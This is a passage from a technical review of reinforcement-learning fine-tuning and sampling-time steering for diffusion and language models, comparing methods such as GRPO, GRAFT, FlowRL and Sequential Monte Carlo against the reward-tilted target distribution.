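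Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, measure the resulting difference in reward between the noisy and noiseless samplers. They write η for the noise level relative to DDPM, so η = 1 matches DDPM and η = 0 is noiseless. A change in the learned score affects the noisy sampler's drift 1 + η² times as strongly as the noiseless sampler's. But the noisy sampler also pulls samples back toward typical values, which weakens the effect of early changes, so the two samplers' outputs can still end up close together.

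In their Gaussian example, where the noising process has length T, a control that would shift the outputs by one unit in the limit of large T shifts them by 1 − exp(−(1 + η²)T²/2) under the noisy sampler and 1 − exp(−T²/2) under the noiseless one. With T = 3 and η = 1, the shifts are 0.9999 and 0.989. But this control can only shift the outputs, so the example does not test whether the two samplers would agree after fine-tuning that also narrows the distribution.

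Sheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO. After 200 steps on ImageReward with η = 1.2, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.92 without noise and 1.03 with it. Both scores were lower after training at η = 1 (0.84 and 0.92) and at η = 1.5 (0.77 and 0.91), so extra noise during training helped only up to a point.

They also trained on PickScore, another preference model, until the rewards collapsed. The table shows how much higher the noisy sampler scored than the noiseless one.

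| Training steps | 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,476 (collapse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward gap | 0.160 | 0.102 | 0.057 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.564 |
| PickScore gap | 0.115 | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.129 | 0.090 | 0.907 |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that the gap narrows as training improves the images. The gap in ImageReward did narrow, but the gap in PickScore, the reward used in training, showed no steady decline. The base model already had a gap on both measures. In exact theory this gap would be zero, so part of the later difference probably comes from finite steps and errors in the learned score. In another experiment, using FLUX.1 and MixGRPO, which mixes noisy and noiseless steps, the gap shrank to about zero, and the noiseless sampler scored higher on ImageReward.

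For average reward, then, deploying without noise seems to cost little before collapse, although this does not establish that the two distributions agree.

### Controlling output KL by rejection

Rejection sampling offers a way to penalise the output KL without computing any likelihoods. Draw an image x from the base model and keep it with probability

exp( (r(x) − r_max)/β )

where r_max is an upper limit on the reward. This is the yes-or-no check from the Bayesian reading of the formula for p*, so the images that survive follow p* exactly. With finely graded rewards and a small β, though, almost nothing survives.

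Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, therefore study more general acceptance rules, such as keeping the best of M images. They show that the accepted images always follow a tilted distribution, but for a reshaped reward r̂, where r̂(x)/β is the logarithm of the probability of accepting x. For the best of M, an image wins only if the other M − 1 score lower, so

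accepted(x) ∝ p(x) × F(r(x))^(M − 1)

where F(r) is the share of the base model's outputs with a reward below r. Their method, GRAFT, trains a model on the accepted images with the standard diffusion loss. Because this training pairs each image with fresh noise, the starting-noise bias does not arise.

The drawback is that best-of-M selection targets a different distribution from the reward-tilted one. It uses only the ranking of the rewards, so it doesn't matter how much the best output wins by. It also raises any output's probability by at most a factor of M. For continuous rewards, the KL divergence of the selected outputs from the base model is log M − (M − 1)/M, which is about 1.8 for M = 16, whatever the reward's scale.

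A variant called P-GRAFT fine-tunes the model only for the early, noisy steps of generation and uses the base model for the rest. It accepts or rejects each partly generated sample according to the reward of the finished sample it leads to. Anil and colleagues argue that the noisier distributions are easier to learn, although they carry less information about the reward. In their molecule experiment, where the reward is 1 for a stable molecule and 0 otherwise, the variance of the reward given the current state was 0.134 at the start, 0.131 halfway and 0.085 with a quarter of the steps left.

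These figures imply a limit on what early shaping can achieve. If P-GRAFT accepts exactly the samples that lead to stable molecules and learns their distribution perfectly, one round closes about 2% of the gap to full stability when it hands over to the base model halfway through denoising, and 37% when it hands over with a quarter of the steps left. Accepting finished molecules would close the whole gap. P-GRAFT's tilt is therefore weaker, but it is easier to learn. On Stable Diffusion 2, P-GRAFT improved VQAScore, a measure of agreement between image and prompt, by 8.81% over the base model and did better than policy-gradient methods.

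### Reward hacking and lost diversity

He and colleagues measured the side effects of GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it either to render legible text, checked by a text-recognition program, or to satisfy GenEval's compositional prompts. In the table, HPSv3 is a preference model not used in training, and diversity is the average distance, in a vision model's feature space, between images for the same prompt. In the runs with β = 0.01, they also did not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation.

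| Task and method | Trained score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text: GRPO, β = 0 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text: GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text: GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval: base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval: GRPO, β = 0 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval: GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval: GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

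Without a KL penalty, GenEval training cut diversity by 29% and lowered the HPSv3 score well below the base model's. Skipping the division by the standard deviation barely helped on its own, giving an HPSv3 of 6.91 and a diversity of 15.91, so most of the protection against these losses came from the penalty. The run with the penalty scored lower on GenEval after the same 2,000 steps.

The proposed remedy, GARDO, has three parts. It applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks least trustworthy because they rank much higher on the trained reward than on two other reward models. It replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the two differ too much, or after a set number of steps. It also multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by that image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group.

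These changes give up the tilted distribution as a target. If every stage reached its penalised optimum, repeatedly replacing the reference would compound the tilt, as repeated reward-weighted regression does. The diversity bonus can also raise variety above the base model's, as it did on GenEval. The results are still good, but the HPSv3 score on that task stayed below the base model's, so some reward hacking probably remained. HPSv3 is a fairer test than two other measures He and colleagues report, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, because GARDO uses those two to decide which images to penalise.

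He et al. argue that a fixed reference model prevents the discovery of behaviour that the base model lacks. They trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, GRPO 9% with a penalty weight of β = 0.04 and 28% with no penalty, and GARDO 38%. The penalty clearly slowed learning, but the tilted distribution does not explain the low score. With a pass-or-fail reward, tilting at β = 0.04 adds 25 to the log-odds of success, which would turn a 1% success rate into near certainty. The 9% more likely reflects incomplete training and imperfect generalisation from smaller numbers.

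## What reinforcement learning of language models reaches instead

Language models have no starting-noise bias, and they assign an exact probability to every response, so reinforcement learning could target the tilted distribution directly. But most commonly used algorithms have a different optimum, partly because of how they score responses and partly because of how they estimate the KL term, which many developers now leave out.

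### GRPO's group scoring

GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of G responses to each prompt and gives response i the score

(r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If all G rewards in a group are equal, every score is zero. Subtracting the mean does little harm. The mean includes the response's own reward, so subtracting it multiplies rewards by 1 − 1/G, which for groups of eight is like raising the KL weight from β to 1.14β.

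Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because the scores then depend on how often the current model succeeds. If a share μ of a large group of responses passes a pass-or-fail check, a correct response scores √((1 − μ)/μ) and a wrong one scores −√(μ/(1 − μ)). The gap between them is 1/√(μ(1 − μ)), which is 2 when half the responses pass and about 10 when 99% do, whereas in the tilted distribution the gap is always 1.

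In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) look for stationary policies, meaning models that another round of training would leave unchanged. They ignore the clipping of large updates and assume that the model can represent any distribution over responses. They conclude that GRPO's stationary policy is not the exponential tilt.

Suppose for now that the penalty is the usual β × KL(model || base model). Within one update the scores are fixed numbers, so the best model is the base model tilted by those scores, and its log-odds of passing exceed the base model's by the gap divided by β. At a stationary policy, the pass rate that produced the scores must also be the pass rate that results from them:

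logit μ = logit A + 1/( β √(μ(1 − μ)) )

where A is the base model's pass rate and logit means the log-odds. Vojnovic and Yun reach the same condition by differentiating the objective. For the tilted distribution the last term would be 1/β. With A = 0.5 and β = 10, the equation gives a pass rate of 0.550, against 0.525 for the tilt. The shift is twice as large because the gap is close to 2.

The difference is much larger at smaller β. With A = 0.5, the equation has no solution when β is below about 1.51, and training pushes the pass rate to 1 because the gap between scores widens faster than the penalty grows. Above 1.51 there are two solutions. At β = 10 they are 0.550 and 0.9999, but the second is unstable, and a model slightly below it would drift down to 0.550.

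Finite groups prevent the runaway because the expected gap cannot exceed √(G − 1). With groups of eight, A = 0.5 and β = 1, the pass rate settles at about 91%, compared with 73% under the tilted distribution. With groups of two, the gap is 1 at every pass rate, so for pass-or-fail rewards the stationary policy is the tilted distribution.

### GRPO's own penalty

GRPO does not actually use this penalty. For a response x with ratio ρ = p(x)/q(x), where q is the model in training, it charges ρ − log ρ − 1. Vojnovic and Yun show that at a stationary policy this has the same effect as penalising KL(base model || model), the divergence in the opposite order. They say it is unclear whether GRPO's designers intended this, since the original motivation for the penalty was to estimate KL(model || base model). The stationary policy then satisfies

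q(x) = p(x) / (1 − S(x)/β)

where S(x) is the average score of x in groups drawn from q. A score of β/2 doubles a response's probability, where an exponential tilt by the same score would multiply it by 1.65 before rescaling. A score of −9β divides it by 10 instead of about 8,100. Compared with the exponential, the formula is more generous to good responses and far more lenient to bad ones.

For pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, the pass rate is

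μ = ( 1 + 2β²A + √(1 + 4β²A(1 − A)) ) / ( 2(1 + β²) )

At A = 0.5 and β = 10 this is again 0.550. The table compares the options at β = 0.5, for a hard prompt and a moderate one.

| Scoring and penalty | Base pass rate 1% | Base pass rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 7% | 88% |
| Groups of two, KL(model \|\| base) | 7% | 88% |
| Groups of two, GRPO's penalty | 51% | 81% |
| Large groups, KL(model \|\| base) | 38% | 100% |
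| Large groups, GRPO's penalty | 80% | 95% |

GRPO's penalty raises the pass rate on hard prompts much more than the tilt does. With large groups, the pass rate is at least 1/(1 + β²) as long as the base model sometimes succeeds, however rarely. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a popular training library, this bound is 99.8%. The tilt's pass rate at this β would be even higher for most prompts, so in practice the two targets differ most at moderate β.

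All the correct responses to a prompt get the same score, so every optimum in the table preserves the base model's relative probabilities among them. For pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's stationary policy is therefore a tilted distribution whose effective KL weight varies from prompt to prompt. Group scoring can explain why GRPO overshoots or undershoots a target pass rate, but not why it loses variety among correct answers.

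With graded rewards, GRPO's penalty produces the reciprocal formula, which is not an exponential tilt of the reward at any β. With groups of two, GRPO uses only the ranking of the rewards.

### Estimating the KL term

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so training software estimates it from the sampled ones. Two estimators are common. Let ρ now be the base model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's, given the preceding text:

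K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both have the correct average, because ρ averages to 1 over tokens drawn from the model. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample, which makes it popular.

Training, however, needs the gradient, and changing the model changes the average of an estimator k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each response, and it changes which responses the model produces:

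gradient of the average of k = average of [ ∇k + k × ∇log q ]

Most implementations compute only one of these terms. Adding k to the training loss keeps the first, and subtracting k from the reward keeps the second. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works through the four combinations and tests each by training language models.

| Estimator and placement | Average effect of the penalty | Training |
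|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct gradient of KL(model \|\| base) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None, since its gradient averages to zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Correct gradient minus that of a token-level KL(base \|\| model) | Collapses |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | Gradient of a token-level KL(base \|\| model) | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but does not restrain the model. Putting K3 in the reward is worse, because the two divergences nearly cancel close to the base model, leaving little restraint, and further away the subtracted one pushes the model away from tokens that the base model favours. Putting K3 in the loss gives the token-by-token version of the reversed penalty that Vojnovic and Yun found. Like the truncated gradient in DPOK, it ignores how early choices affect later penalties.

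Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so the comparison isolates the KL term. Putting K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Putting K1 in the loss destabilised Llama at three of the four values of β.

Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward was more accurate. At β = 0.05, its relative gains in accuracy over K3 in the loss were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. The experiments did not measure distance from p*. Still, of the four set-ups, only K1 in the reward, without division by the standard deviation, has the tilted distribution as its exact optimum, and choosing it does not reduce accuracy.

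Large training runs often update the model on responses from an older version, in which case none of the four combinations gives the exact gradient. Shah and colleagues found that in these asynchronous runs, training without a KL term was unstable, while the two previously stable options remained stable.

### Training without a KL term

Some developers drop the KL penalty, arguing that it limits long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, if the reward is pass-or-fail, the model's final mixture of correct answers depends on the training path.

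Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that path for a model with one adjustable logit per output. Under exact gradient ascent,

rate of change of log( q(x)/q(y) ) = q(x) a(x) − q(y) a(y)

where a is the reward minus the average reward. Each output's current probability multiplies its own update, which is why B pulled ahead of C under gradient ascent in the three-output model. Better exploration would not help, because the effect is present even when the gradient is exact.

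Sinha and colleagues describe the log-ratio as growing linearly, which would make the ratio grow exponentially and collapse inevitable. But the log-ratio grows linearly only while the right-hand side stays constant. With a pass-or-fail reward, the right-hand side shrinks, because a(x) approaches zero for correct outputs as the pass rate approaches 1. In the three-output model, the ratio of B to C eventually grows only as the square root of training time, and when it reaches 100, only about one output in 70,000 still fails. The model does collapse, but slowly, and mostly after accuracy has almost stopped improving. Dividing by the standard deviation speeds up the collapse by making the ratio grow in proportion to time, though with a single prompt and large groups the model passes through the same mixtures.

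A real network shares parameters between responses and prompts, so its ratios can change faster or slower than this. A small group can also miss a rare correct answer, which then gets no reinforcement and loses probability to the answers that were sampled.

Adding a KL term back does not reliably solve the problem. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO plus either a KL penalty or a related symmetric penalty. With all five methods, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose for a while and then fell abruptly. They attribute this to the model concentrating on a single strategy, and prove that a fixed penalty cannot prevent concentration when one strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β. But the exact tilted distribution also concentrates under those conditions, and the theorem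 does not explain why a penalised model would abandon strategies that work equally well.

### A network that cannot represent the target

Dymetman offers an explanation for that case. The filtered model is the limit of the tilted distribution as β shrinks, but a real network may be unable to represent either one, and then training has to choose among the distributions that the network can represent. For two candidates q and q′ and a pass-or-fail reward,

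KL(q || p*) − KL(q′ || p*) = KL(q || p) − KL(q′ || p) − (1/β) × ( pass rate of q − pass rate of q′ )

The two divergences from the base model p are fixed, while 1/β grows without limit as β approaches zero. So at a small enough β, even a tiny advantage in pass rate outweighs any loss of variety.

Dymetman illustrates this with five outputs, the first three of which are correct. The last column gives the total variation distance from the filtered model, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

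| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Pass rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Varied candidate | 0.186 | 0.409 | 0.335 | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Lopsided candidate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The varied candidate closely matches the filtered model but makes a few more errors. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.44, against 1.22 for the lopsided candidate. The lopsided candidate's KL is therefore 0.78 higher, and its pass rate is 0.05 higher, so it scores better on the penalised objective when 0.05/β exceeds 0.78, or when β is below about 0.064. A developer who lowered β past that point to get closer to the filtered model would instead get the lopsided candidate, which is further from it.

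If the network could represent the filtered model, this choice would not arise, because the filtered model beats both candidates at small β. The argument depends on the claim that a network can easily memorise one right answer but has difficulty spreading probability correctly over many.

A toy experiment shows the limitation. The outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so its third token cannot depend directly on the first. It can still produce a correct sequence every time by repeating one token throughout.

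With only 27 sequences, Dymetman could compute every gradient exactly. As β fell, the model concentrated on fewer and fewer sequences:

| β | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that the trained model stopped producing. At small β, the trained model's distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, although the same kind of network can get within about 0.37 of it.

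However, the network closest to the filtered distribution by forward KL, KL(filtered || model), passes only about 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. No network of this kind has both high accuracy and the right variety, so a developer who needs correct answers might reasonably prefer the collapsed network.

The experiment exaggerates the limits of modern language models, which can look back at all the preceding text, but they face a harder version of the same problem. To sample from the filtered model token by token, a network has to compute at each step how likely the base model is to finish correctly from there, and for a difficult proof that can be nearly as hard as finding the proof. Dymetman cites theorems showing that for some base models and simple checkers, no standard language model can match the filtered distribution, and presents the link to collapse in practice as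 a qualitative prediction.

Collapse can also occur when the model has enough capacity. When Dymetman let the toy model see both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the target exactly, gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β. The model moved toward a single sequence early in training because this raised the pass rate steeply, before the KL term had much influence. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the problem, which suggests that lowering β gradually would help.

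### Other divergences toward the same target

If the reverse KL drives a limited network toward a few answers, one reply is to keep the target and change the measure of distance. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the filtered model as an explicit target and minimise an α-divergence, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. Their method, α-DPG, is a policy gradient in which the reward of a sampled response x is

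( filtered(x)/q(x) )^(1 − α) − 1

with a cap on large values. Wrong responses always get −1. Computing filtered(x) requires the base model's pass rate on each prompt, which they estimate from samples.

Suppose the three-output model has drifted to probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C, while the filtered model has 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The rewards are then:

| α | A (wrong) | B (correct, too common) | C (correct, too rare) |
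|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.13 | 1 |
| 0.99 | −1 | −0.003 | 0.014 |

At α = 0, the update moves probability from B to C even though both are correct. At α = 0.99, B and C get almost the same reward, and the method is close to an ordinary policy gradient with no KL term. If all the samples came from the base model, α = 0 would amount to fine-tuning on the base model's correct answers.

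Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. They measured accuracy as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and coverage as pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts does. Low values of α gave the highest coverage of any method they compared, and high values gave high accuracy. The models lay along the frontier where neither measure could improve without a loss in the other, so a developer could trade accuracy for coverage, or the reverse, by changing the divergence.

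Reverse KL, which has been blamed for the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning generally, is only part of the explanation. A network that could represent the tilted distribution would reach it under either direction of KL if trained to the optimum.

*FlowRL* shows why this distinction matters. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, set out to match the whole reward distribution instead of maximising reward. In its basic form their loss for a sampled response is

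( log Z + log q(x) − log p(x) − r(x)/β )²

which is zero for every response only if q is the tilted distribution. A small extra network learns log Z for each prompt. Zhu and colleagues prove that on the model's own samples this loss has the same expected gradient, up to scale, as the reverse KL. The method is therefore a different way of estimating the usual update, and it offers no protection against Dymetman's problem.

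The version they trained also changes the target. It standardises rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and divides log q(x) − log p(x) by response length to control gradients. Zero loss then requires a change in log-probability proportional to length, so longer correct responses gain more than shorter ones. Suppose the base model is right half the time, and half of its correct responses are twice as long as the others. At the strong tilt used in the experiments, the long ones would become 1.56 times as common as the short ones, whereas the tilted distribution would keep them equally common.

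Zhu and colleagues report that their method improves accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by an average of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, an older policy-gradient method, and produces more varied solutions. The accuracy figures are averages over 16 attempts per question, so they do not measure coverage. *GFlowRL* (2026) keeps the approach but estimates log Z from the sampled group instead of using a network, which was unstable in large-scale training.

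*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL. Its alternative, DMPO, gives each response in a GRPO group a target share proportional to the exponential of its reward, and a model share based on its log-probability per token. DMPO then adds a term to GRPO that penalises the squared difference between the two shares. The paper presents this as an approximation to forward KL, but the responses all come from the current model, so the term cannot bring back a solution that the model no longer produces. The group target also leaves out the base model. On hard optimisation puzzles such as route planning, DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9% for quality relative to near-optimal solutions, against 40.1% for GRPO, and on mathematics it gained 2.0%.

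Sinha and colleagues tested coverage more directly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs consistent with some observations, and counted how many of those answers the trained model could produce. Their method, IPS-GRPO, divides each reward by how often that answer appears in the group.

| Share of valid answers found | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
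|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

FlowRL did worse than GRPO on two of the three tasks, although its stated target is a distribution. IPS-GRPO did much better, but without a KL term its optimum makes every valid answer equally likely, regardless of how likely each was under the base model. With the KL penalty that Sinha and colleagues used in these runs, the optimum lies between that uniform distribution and the base model, so the high coverage comes from a target other than the reward-tilted distribution.

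## Steering at sampling time and the limits of computation

Developers can also aim for the tilted distribution without changing the model's weights, by correcting each sample while the model generates it. This method needs no new training when the reward changes, but every image takes more computation to generate.

The ideal correction is the one that fine-tuning is meant to learn. With the memoryless schedule, it adds ½σ²∇log h to the base velocity, where h is again the average of exp(r/β) over the finished samples that a half-finished one could become. A fine-tuned network stores an approximation to this term, whereas a sampling-time method has to re-estimate it at every step.

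### The error from using a few draws

The sampler usually replaces h with a plug-in estimate, which is the average of exp(r/β) over N completions of the half-finished sample, each made with fresh noise. Each completion requires extra network evaluations, so N is small and may be just 1.

With one draw, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the correction becomes the gradient of r/β at a single random completion. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the randomness averages out along the trajectory as the steps get shorter. A bias remains because the sampler then follows the gradient of the average reward instead of the gradient of log h.

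They work out the size of this bias for a standard Gaussian base model with the reward r(x)/β = −λ|x − a|², where λ = 1/β. In this case, the one-draw correction has the same error as VGG-Flow, which scores the predicted image. Both are too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λv, where v is the variance of the possible completions. At λ = 1, this factor falls from 3 at the start of generation to 2 halfway through and 1 at the end.

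The output variance is 1/(1 + 2λ) under the exact tilt and exp(−2λ) with one draw. The table shows the results at λ = 1 and an attempt to correct the variance by lowering λ.

| | Mean moves toward a | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 67% | 0.333 |
| One draw | 108% | 0.135 |
| One draw, with λ lowered to 0.55 | 77% | 0.333 |

The mean can pass a because the correction depends on the average completion under the noisy process. This average is closer to the base model's mean than the point the noiseless sampler is heading for is. When the average completion reaches a, the sampler is already heading past it, and later corrections only partly bring it back.

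Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, although nothing is wrong with the reward or the base model in their example. The samples score higher than samples from p* would and are less varied as a result. A developer who saw this in practice might blame the reward model for an error caused by the sampler.

### More draws or a damped reward

Extra draws reduce the bias slowly. The N-draw estimate is an average of the completions weighted by exp(r/β), so it can't lie beyond the furthest draw. The furthest of N draws from a standard bell curve is, on average, at most √(2 log N) from the centre. This bound is 2.0 for 8 draws and 3.7 for 1,000. Dandapanthula and Boffi use this bound to show that the outputs with N draws stay within a constant times √(log N) of the outputs with one draw.

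This matters more the farther the reward's peak, a, is from the base model's usual outputs. Near the start of generation at λ = 1, the exact correction points to an average completion two thirds of the way to a. For the draws to reach that far, N has to be at least exp(2d²/9), where d is the distance to a in standard deviations. That is about 8 draws for d = 3, about 3,000 for d = 6 and over 4 billion for d = 10, which is infeasible.

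In the Gaussian case a cheaper remedy is available, since the size of the error is known. Reward damping replaces λ with

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λv_t), where v_t = s²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + s²t²)

and s is the standard deviation of the base model's outputs. With s = 1 and λ = 1, the strength rises from 0.33 at the start to 0.5 halfway and 1 at the end. One draw per step then gives the tilted distribution exactly. For other base models the formula is only a guide, and Dandapanthula and Boffi treat s as a setting to tune.

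Huang and colleagues, who steer the noiseless flow directly, limit the loss of variety by turning guidance off partway through. Their practical algorithm evaluates the reward at the point where the unguided flow would end, which in the Gaussian case shrinks the variance exponentially as λ grows. Stopping early can restore the variance, but the mean then moves less toward a. If guidance stops when the variance matches the tilt's value of 0.333, their formulas imply that the mean has moved 42% of the way to a, compared with 67% under the tilt.

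### Distant modes and best-of-n

So far the base model has had one mode. When it has several, the tilt also changes how often each one occurs. The exact h includes every finished sample that could still result, so a distant mode with a very high reward contributes strongly even if the sample is unlikely to end there. But a few random completions will usually all land in the nearest mode, and their gradients carry no information about the distant one.

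Dandapanthula and Boffi isolate the problem in an example with two equally likely, well-separated modes. The reward is 0 to the right of the midpoint and −R to the left. Under p*, the right-hand mode has a share of 1/(1 + exp(−R/β)). Plug-in guidance leaves the share at one half for any N, because the reward's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Their remedy is to keep the best of n complete samples, as GRAFT does. The kept sample comes from the wrong mode only if all n samples do, so the share of kept samples from the right-hand mode becomes 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

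| R/β | Tilted distribution | Guidance alone | Best of 2 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 50% | 75% | 99.6% |

Best-of-n picks the better mode but does not reproduce the tilt's proportions, because its formula does not include R or β. Best of 2 roughly matches those proportions in the first row and best of 8 in the second, but choosing n this way requires knowing how the modes compare. With a graded reward, keeping the top sample also moves the outputs closer to the peak within each mode.

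The step reward is an extreme case. When Dandapanthula and Boffi repeated the experiment with a smooth reward centred near the right-hand mode, guidance did shift samples toward that mode. A checkerboard test, in which the base model covers 18 squares evenly and the reward is a smooth bump, lies between these cases. The total variance of the exact tilt was 0.46, against 1.93 for guidance with one draw and 1.40 with eight. Guidance left many samples in low-reward squares, so the samples were too spread out, which is the opposite of the single-mode error.

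### Results on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi also tried both remedies on FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured how blue the picture was. For a prompt about an artist painting by candlelight, ordinary guidance produced flat blue images without the artist or the candles, while damped guidance kept both. They report that damping with one draw limited such failures at least as well as eight draws without damping, using an eighth of the computation per step.

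This evidence consists of example pictures, four per setting. It is also hard to attribute the results to the time-varying schedule. With the values they used for most prompts (λ = 100 and s = 0.1), the formula gives a strength of 33 to 34 throughout the first half of generation, so damping during that half is almost the same as constant guidance at a third of the strength. They also rescale every gradient to unit length, which removes the dependence on distance that the Gaussian analysis relies on.

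In their test of mode selection, the prompt describes a diner with a neon sign that contains the word "ECLIPSE". The reward is a vision-language model's log-odds that the word is clearly legible, and the table gives the corresponding probability.

| | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| One draw | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Eight draws | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
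| One draw, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Guidance with one draw lowered the score it was meant to raise. This is a failure to optimise, so the term "reward hacking", which Dandapanthula and Boffi also apply here, does not fit well. Damping fixed this. With best of 16, all four methods were within the margin of error of each other, so selection alone did nearly as well as guidance and selection together for this prompt. The comparison covers one prompt and 20 images per method.

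### Sequential Monte Carlo steering

Best-of-n uses the reward only after the images are finished. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) makes selections along the way. Feynman–Kac steering, its main form for diffusion models, runs many samples, or particles, in parallel and repeats three operations:

1. Each particle takes one noisy step under the base model.
2. The algorithm gives it the weight g(new state)/g(old state), where g is some estimate of h.
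3. It draws a new population from the current one in proportion to the weights, so promising particles multiply and poor ones disappear.

At the last step, g equals exp(r/β). If the algorithm also weights the starting noise by g, the intermediate values of g cancel along every path and the weights multiply to exp(r/β). With unlimited particles, the population therefore follows p* exactly, however poor the intermediate estimates are. The algorithm also avoids the starting-noise bias, because it drops particles with unfavourable starting noise.

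The two-step version of the three-output model shows the cancellation. At β = 1, using the plain average reward in place of the soft value sends 68% of particles into the {A, B} branch instead of the correct 71%. The final weights correct for this, giving the correct output shares of 27% A, 44% B and 29% C.

Twisted samplers, such as the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, also steer each particle with the gradient of the estimate. They then multiply the particle's weight by the base model's probability for the step divided by the steered sampler's probability for the same step. The samplers therefore use guidance only to propose steps, and the weights remove the bias it introduces.

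With a finite population of particles, the weights become very unequal. Suppose an image had ten independent features, each following a bell curve, and the tilt moved each feature's mean by one standard deviation. If the algorithm applied all the weight at the end, the effective share of particles would be exp(−10), or about one in 22,000, and every further feature would divide it by about 2.7. Selecting along the way avoids most of this loss if g is accurate. But a particle discarded early cannot be recovered, and g is usually the reward of a one-step prediction of the finished image. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that such predictions can be badly biased when the sample is still mostly noise.

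Selection also reduces variety, because copies of a particle share the same path up to the moment of copying, and late copies finish as nearly the same picture. Each image on its own may be close to a sample from p*, but the batch varies much less than independent samples would. In *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show examples of this collapse and argue that SMC therefore mainly suits users who want a single image.

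Kim and colleagues' alternative keeps every particle. At several points during generation, it finds the particle whose predicted image scores highest and steers all the others toward that image. It ranked first in 29 of 36 comparisons with SMC and ordinary best-of-n. They prove that this rule is the limit of an estimate of the exact correction as β goes to zero. The method therefore does not target any finite tilt, and its high rewards are little evidence of how well anyone can sample from p* at a chosen β.

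### Cheaper draws and learned values

Both guidance and SMC would improve with a better estimate of h. Simulating the rest of the process gives draws from the correct distribution, but it requires running a full sampler inside every step of another. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce each draw in one evaluation. The network takes a half-finished sample, the time and a fresh noise field, and outputs one possible finished image. Changing the noise field gives another independent draw, and differentiating the result gives the gradient of h.

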